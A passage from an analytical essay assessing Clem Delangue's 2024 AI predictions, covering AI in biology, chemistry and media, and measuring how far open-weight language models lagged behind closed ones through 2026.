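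The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry confirmed an earlier breakthrough but isn't evidence of another in 2024, so it doesn't count against his mark. The committee gave half to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer, which he first did in 2003, and half to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for predicting protein structures with AlphaFold 2, which dates from 2020.

Delangue was too hard on himself here. AlphaFold 3 was a scientific breakthrough, and Chai-1 and Boltz-1 made most of it open within the year. If he meant practical use, such as a new medicine, he was right to call it a miss, but that seems unlikely, since a drug usually takes ten years or more to get from the laboratory to patients. He may have expected a moment that the public would notice, as it had noticed ChatGPT, and he put biology and chemistry on his list again for 2025. By 2026 leading research had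 moved from predicting natural molecules to designing new ones. In September 2025, for example, a team reported 16 working viruses with genomes generated by Evo models. Tests of whether such designs help patients were still under way in 2026.

### Chemistry

The biggest AI result in chemistry came about a month too early to count toward Delangue's 2024 predictions. In the last days of November 2023, Google DeepMind published GNoME, a system that searches for new crystals, the class of solids that includes most battery and chip materials. It proposed 2.2 million structures and calculated that 380,000 of them were stable, meaning they should not break down into other known compounds. Turing Post listed the paper in the same issue as his predictions.

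Chemists soon questioned its value. In April 2024 Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined a sample of the structures and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, or combined rare radioactive elements that made them impractical for products. Chemists also can't learn how to make a crystal from a calculation that it is stable. These objections suggest that the number of predicted structures is a poor measure of progress, but they don't show that the predictions were wrong.

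Work in 2024 moved a little closer to practical use. In January, Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory described a search that narrowed 32 million candidate battery materials to 18. They made one of the 18 and built a working test battery with it, and estimated that the material could use up to 70% less lithium than existing ones. In October, Meta released more than 110 million materials calculations on Hugging Face for others to train models on. In December, Radical Ventures reported that Amazon would test an AI-designed material for capturing carbon dioxide at one of its data centres. The trial was to start in 2025, and Radical is an investor in the company that designed the material.

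None of this matched AlphaFold 3 in its field, and Delangue was fair to score his chemistry prediction as a miss. He could have claimed a hit by pointing to the Nobel Prize in Chemistry or by counting AlphaFold 3's predictions about drugs as chemistry, but he didn't. In 2026 the main difficulty is still that models can suggest candidate materials much faster than laboratories can make and test them, as GNoME's critics pointed out.

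### AI-generated media

Delangue's fifth prediction was that "a popular media" would be mostly AI-generated, and his evidence was NotebookLM. Google's tool turns uploaded documents into an Audio Overview, a podcast-style discussion of their contents between two artificial voices. Google showed an early prototype in May 2024 (Google, *100 things we announced at I/O 2024*, 2024) and released the feature in September. It quickly became popular, and many people were startled by how natural the voices sounded.

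NotebookLM is still a weak example. All of its audio is AI-generated because that is the only kind it makes, and by that standard any image generator would have fulfilled the prediction years earlier. The natural meaning is that AI would come to dominate a medium people already used, and podcasts were nowhere near that. Google said in December that people had listened to more than 350 years' worth of Audio Overviews in three months, or about 3 million hours. Americans alone spend more than 700 million hours a week on podcasts, by Edison Research's 2025 estimate, so NotebookLM's share would have been around 0.03%.

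Delangue's prediction would have fared better if it had been about written media. Originality AI, which sells software for detecting machine-written text, estimated in November 2024 that AI had probably written 54% of longer English posts on LinkedIn. Pangram Labs, a competitor, put the figure for the blogging site Medium at 47%. Graphite, a marketing firm, later sampled 65,000 web articles and found that AI had written slightly more than half of those published in November 2024. AI text was much less common on Wikipedia, where Princeton researchers flagged only about 5% of new English articles in August 2024.

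The LinkedIn figure comes closest to fulfilling the prediction literally, since LinkedIn is popular and 54% is most. But the detection software sometimes mistakes human writing for AI writing. If it caught every AI post and wrongly flagged 8% of human ones, an observed 54% would mean a true share of exactly half. If it also missed some AI posts, the true share would be higher. The companies also profit from concern about AI text, and their figures don't separate posts that AI wrote from posts that a person drafted and AI polished.

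These are all shares of what people publish, which can differ greatly from what people read or hear. Graphite found that humans still wrote 86% of the articles in Google's search results. The music service Deezer reported in January 2025 that about 10% of the tracks it received each day were entirely AI-generated, and by January 2026 the share was about 39%, or 60,000 tracks a day. Such music made up only about 0.5% of listening in 2025, and Deezer considered most of that listening to be fraud, in which bots play tracks to collect royalties.

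Feeds made entirely of AI-generated video arrived in autumn 2025. Meta launched Vibes in September, and OpenAI followed within days with its Sora app, which worked like TikTok but showed only AI clips. Sora reportedly passed a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026), and iAfrica puts its peak at about 3.3 million downloads in November. By January it had dropped out of the top 100 iPhone apps in the United States. OpenAI closed the app on 26 April 2026. The company had told Engadget that demand for computing was growing and that the team would focus on simulating the world for robotics (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026).

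Counting Delangue's prediction as a hit is therefore generous. NotebookLM doesn't support it, and the LinkedIn estimate does so only if the detector is accurate and long posts count as a medium of their own. On a loose reading, he was right about the direction and roughly a year early. Sora's short life also suggests that many people will try a feed made entirely by AI but won't necessarily stay. In 2026, people mostly saw AI-generated material mixed in with other content.

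## Open models against the best closed models

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it had led the field for more than eight months when Delangue predicted that "open-source" models would catch up with the best closed ones. No other developer had produced a better model by December 2023, according to *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* (Willison, 2024). GPT-4 stayed ahead for roughly a year, the longest lead that Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, has measured.

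In late 2023, open-weight models were well behind the best closed models. Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released that December, scored about 71% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, while GPT-4 scored about 86%. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On the 2026 version, the original GPT-4 scores 126.0 and Yi-34B, a Chinese open-weight model from November 2023, scores 117.4. That difference is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

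Rob Toews, the investor who had also forecast the end of Stability AI, predicted that the best closed models would go on beating the best open ones "by a meaningful margin" in 2024 and beyond, as Radical Ventures reported. He argued that following is easier than leading. OpenAI built GPT-4 as a "mixture of experts", a design in which only some parts of the model work on each piece of text. This was a large risk because nobody had shown that the design would work at such a size. Mistral could copy the idea months later, knowing that it worked. This is a good argument that open models will always lag, but not that they will lag by much, since the lag should be short if copying is easy.

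### From Llama 3.1 to DeepSeek-R1

Epoch AI published the scores below in October 2025. It refits its scale as new results come in, so these scores aren't strictly comparable with the 2026 scores above.

| Model | Release | Access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | June 2023 version | closed | 122.1 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | closed | 128.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 20 June 2024 | closed | 130.0 |
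| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 23 July 2024 | open-weight | 128.1 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 12 September 2024 | closed | 134.6 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 5 December 2024 | closed | 140.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 26 December 2024 | open-weight | 132.3 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | announced 20 December 2024, released April 2025 | closed | 144.2 |

Llama 3.1 405B easily passed GPT-4 and came within half a point of GPT-4o. That autumn, Benaich (2024) wrote in *The State of AI Report 2024* that the gap between open and proprietary models "appears to be no more". Daniel Jeffries's forecast of an open-weight model as good as GPT-4 had probably come true. In *Grading my 2024 AI predictions*, another forecaster counted Llama 3.1 as fulfilling a similar prediction.

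But matching GPT-4 is a different claim from matching the best closed model, which changes as new models are released. Llama 3.1 took about 16 months to match the first GPT-4, according to an Epoch study that TIME reported in 2024. By then the best closed model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Llama 3.1 scored two points below it. That gap is within the margin of error for scores like these, so one can argue that an open-weight model was level with the best closed one that summer.

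If so, it lasted seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September. This was a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Earlier models had improved mainly through more training, whereas o1-preview also improved when it used more computing time on each question. It scored more than six points above Llama 3.1.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in the last week of the year. It was the best open-weight model yet on this scale, and DeepSeek trained it with about a tenth of the computing that Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 94.1 for DeepSeek-V3 and 95.5 for GPT-4o on four older tests, with the best result of that period set at 100. But DeepSeek-V3 wasn't a reasoning model, and it finished the year eight points behind o1 on Epoch's scale. DeepSeek-R1,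 the open-weight model that came close to o1, arrived on 20 January 2025, just under three weeks after Delangue's deadline.

### What QwQ could do

In December 2024, Delangue and Toews each marked his own prediction right, and both cited Alibaba's QwQ. Delangue offered it as proof. Toews conceded, according to Radical Ventures' summary of his scorecard, that QwQ-32B-Preview appeared to rival o1 only months after o1's launch.

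In late November, Alibaba released QwQ, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as the largest Llama 3.1. Its developers' published scores allow a comparison on four tests.

| Test | QwQ | o1-preview | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (a hard school maths contest) | 50% | 45% | 79% | 80% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths problems) | 91% | 86% | 96% | 97% |
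| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 65% | 73% | 76% | 72% |
| LiveCodeBench (recent programming problems) | 50% | 54% | 63% | 66% |

QwQ beat o1-preview on both maths tests and lost to it on science and programming. The AIME has only 30 questions a year, so QwQ's lead on it was fewer than two questions. The programming comparison is less precise because that test's questions change over time. DeepSeek later listed QwQ at 54.5% on GPQA Diamond, well below Alibaba's figure. Alibaba also warned that the model could switch languages mid-answer, get stuck in circular reasoning and do worse at common sense than at maths. On 2 December it was therefore fair to say that an open-weight model had matched the best closed ones at competition maths, but not that it had matched them in general.

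That was out of date three days later, when the full o1 came out. It beat QwQ on all four tests, and by 29 percentage points on the AIME. Epoch AI found that o1 scored 20 points higher on GPQA Diamond than Microsoft's Phi-4, the best downloadable model in its comparison, and 29 points higher on a set of hard maths problems. Replacing Phi-4's score with the one Alibaba reported for QwQ would roughly halve the gap on GPQA Diamond.

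Delangue also credited "dozens of others", which suggests that he was comparing them with a weaker model than o1-preview, since there weren't dozens of open-weight models that rivalled o1-preview in December 2024. But Willison counted 70 models, open and closed, that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a public leaderboard by the end of the year. If Delangue meant the best closed model at the time he made the prediction, his mark is justified and he didn't need QwQ as an example.

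Toews's defence also has a weakness. After conceding that QwQ might rival o1, he argued that the most important innovations still came from closed labs. That is probably true of o1, but his forecast was about performance, and an open model that copied o1 perfectly would have refuted it. The full o1 is much better evidence for his mark than that argument.

DeepSeek-R1 has a stronger claim than QwQ to have caught up. It scored slightly higher than o1 on three of the four tests and lower on science. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka described it as comparable to the best closed models of its time. But Cloutier and colleagues found R1 12.1 points behind o1 on a broader set of tests that included Humanity's Last Exam, a notoriously difficult exam. DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated version in May 2025.

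### How to measure a lag

Researchers often express the gap between open and closed models as time, because a five-point difference means little to anyone who doesn't know the test. They take an open model's score, find the first closed model that reached it, and count the days between the two releases. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, which is a gap of 130 days, or about 4.3 months.

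This assumes that R1 reached the level of o1-preview but not that of any later closed model. If R1 fell short of o1-preview, as Cloutier and colleagues found, the lag lasted until the May update, or about 8.5 months. If R1 had reached the level of the full o1, the lag would be only 46 days.

Lags are especially unreliable when closed models are improving slowly. If the best closed score rises by *r* points a month, an error of *e* points in the open model's score changes the lag by *e*/*r* months. Between the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the best OpenAI score on Epoch's scale rose by about 0.57 points a month, so a two-point error would change the lag by three and a half months. Between GPT-4o and o1, the score rose three times as fast, so the same error would change the lag by just over a month.

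This helps explain why estimates of Llama 3.1's lag differ so much. Epoch's 2024 study matched it to the first GPT-4, released 16 months earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that matched it to GPT-4o, released 71 days earlier. A modest disagreement about Llama's quality is enough to produce this difference.

The same problem arises with DeepSeek-V3. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses another Artificial Analysis index to match V3 to Claude 3 Opus, which gives a lag of 9.8 months, the longest it records. Epoch's October 2025 scores put V3 well above Claude 3 Opus. By those scores, OpenAI's reasoning models first passed V3's level on 12 September 2024, which gives a lag of about three and a half months (105 days).

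### Measurements up to December 2026

The Epoch AI study that TIME reported in 2024 put open models about a year behind. In October 2025 Epoch put the average lag at three months. Much of the change must come from the method rather than from faster progress by open models, because the new average went back to January 2023 and covered the whole period of the earlier study.

For its next estimate, in May 2026, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model available on each day from January to late May with past leaders. Scores are uncertain, so the researchers randomly resampled their benchmark results many times and recalculated the scale each time. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of recalculations. The average lag was four months under this rule, which favors open models. It would be six months if the open model's central score had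 to be higher.

In 2026, researchers compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they chose a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model an open model reached each score. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions outsiders are not supposed to see. On both kinds, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since.

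The most likely reason for the difference is that developers of open models train more heavily on public tests or similar tasks. But part of it may arise because some people who run private tests keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions can perform slightly worse than the originals. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two more results from autumn 2026 that fall between the public and private figures: a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

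A widely repeated claim that the gap between open and closed models was smallest in August 2024 comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The report uses scores from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores that work like chess ratings. GPT-4 led the best open-weight model by 174 points in May 2023. Llama 3.1 cut the closed models' lead to 7 points by August 2024, but by March 2026 the lead was 49 points. Under the usual chess formula, voters would prefer the closed model about 73% of the time with a 174-point lead, 51% with a 7-point lead and 57% with a 49-point lead.

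The report's own figures, though, show a smaller gap in February 2025 than in August 2024. In a passage on the United States and China, it puts DeepSeek-R1 only 5 points behind o1, the leading American model, in February. So the gap shrank to almost nothing by August, widened with o1-preview, and then shrank to slightly below its August level with R1. That fits the study of 17 benchmarks better than the headline does. Arena is also a forgiving test of parity, because two models can give equally pleasant answers to everyday questions and still differ greatly on hard ones. Stanford HAI notes evidence that developers can tune models to do well on it.

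There is no agreement on whether open models are gaining on closed ones. Cloutier and colleagues found that the time open models took to catch up had roughly halved with each generation, and that the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. But they measured the time taken to reach the first leading closed model of each generation, and closed developers keep releasing new models after that one. Anthropic, for example, had released Opus 4.7 four days before Kimi K2.6 appeared.

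In the middle of 2026, Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to open models' lag behind closed ones on Artificial Analysis's main index. The line reached zero around 3 December 2026, but he didn't believe the projection. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), he repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks from the same company and found an average lag of just under five months that had barely changed. The main exception was coding, where open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two. On most of the other tests, the lag had grown moderately.

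Open models had not reached parity with closed ones when Raschka published his figures on 3 December. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on the index he used, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. A closed model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind by Raschka's count.

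A single number also doesn't show which tasks open models do well. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expects them to be in "perpetual catch-up" and notes that they do far worse on a few unusual tests than on popular ones. He also thinks they are much closer to closed models than many people expected, given how much more money the leading closed developers can spend.

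### Whether the second prediction came true

The best case for counting the prediction as a hit starts with DeepSeek-V3, which was about as good as GPT-4o, the model that powered ChatGPT at the end of 2024. A company could therefore download a model roughly equal to ChatGPT's for most everyday work. Open-weight models had also caught up with the best closed model of December 2023, come within the margin of error of the leading model in summer 2024, and matched o1-preview at competition maths. Planning for good open models at the start of the year, as Delangue advised, would have been worthwhile.

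No open-weight model clearly led or tied the best closed models on a broad set of tests at any time in 2024. On 31 December the best one was eight points behind o1 on Epoch's scale. Yi-34B had been nearly nine points behind GPT-4 when Delangue made his prediction. Epoch refitted the scale between those two figures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that open models improved enormously but ended the year about as far behind as they began. People with the hardest problems had good reason to pay for o1. Cloutier and colleagues go further and say that nobody did economically valuable work even with R1, which is surely an exaggeration.

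Delangue's prediction was wrong if "the best closed-source LLMs" means the best ones on 31 December 2024, which is the natural reading. That reading also makes Toews's forecast right. On a looser reading, Delangue was right, because he predicted that open models would compete with closed ones, and by the end of the year they did.

In the strict sense of "open-source", the prediction would fail by much more. The Open Source Initiative, the best-known authority on the term, issued a definition for AI in October 2024, and Meta and DeepSeek didn't publish enough about their training data to meet it. Meta's licence also required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the definition requires. Developers can provide one if they choose,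 as a public consortium in Switzerland did when it released a model with its weights, data and training code.
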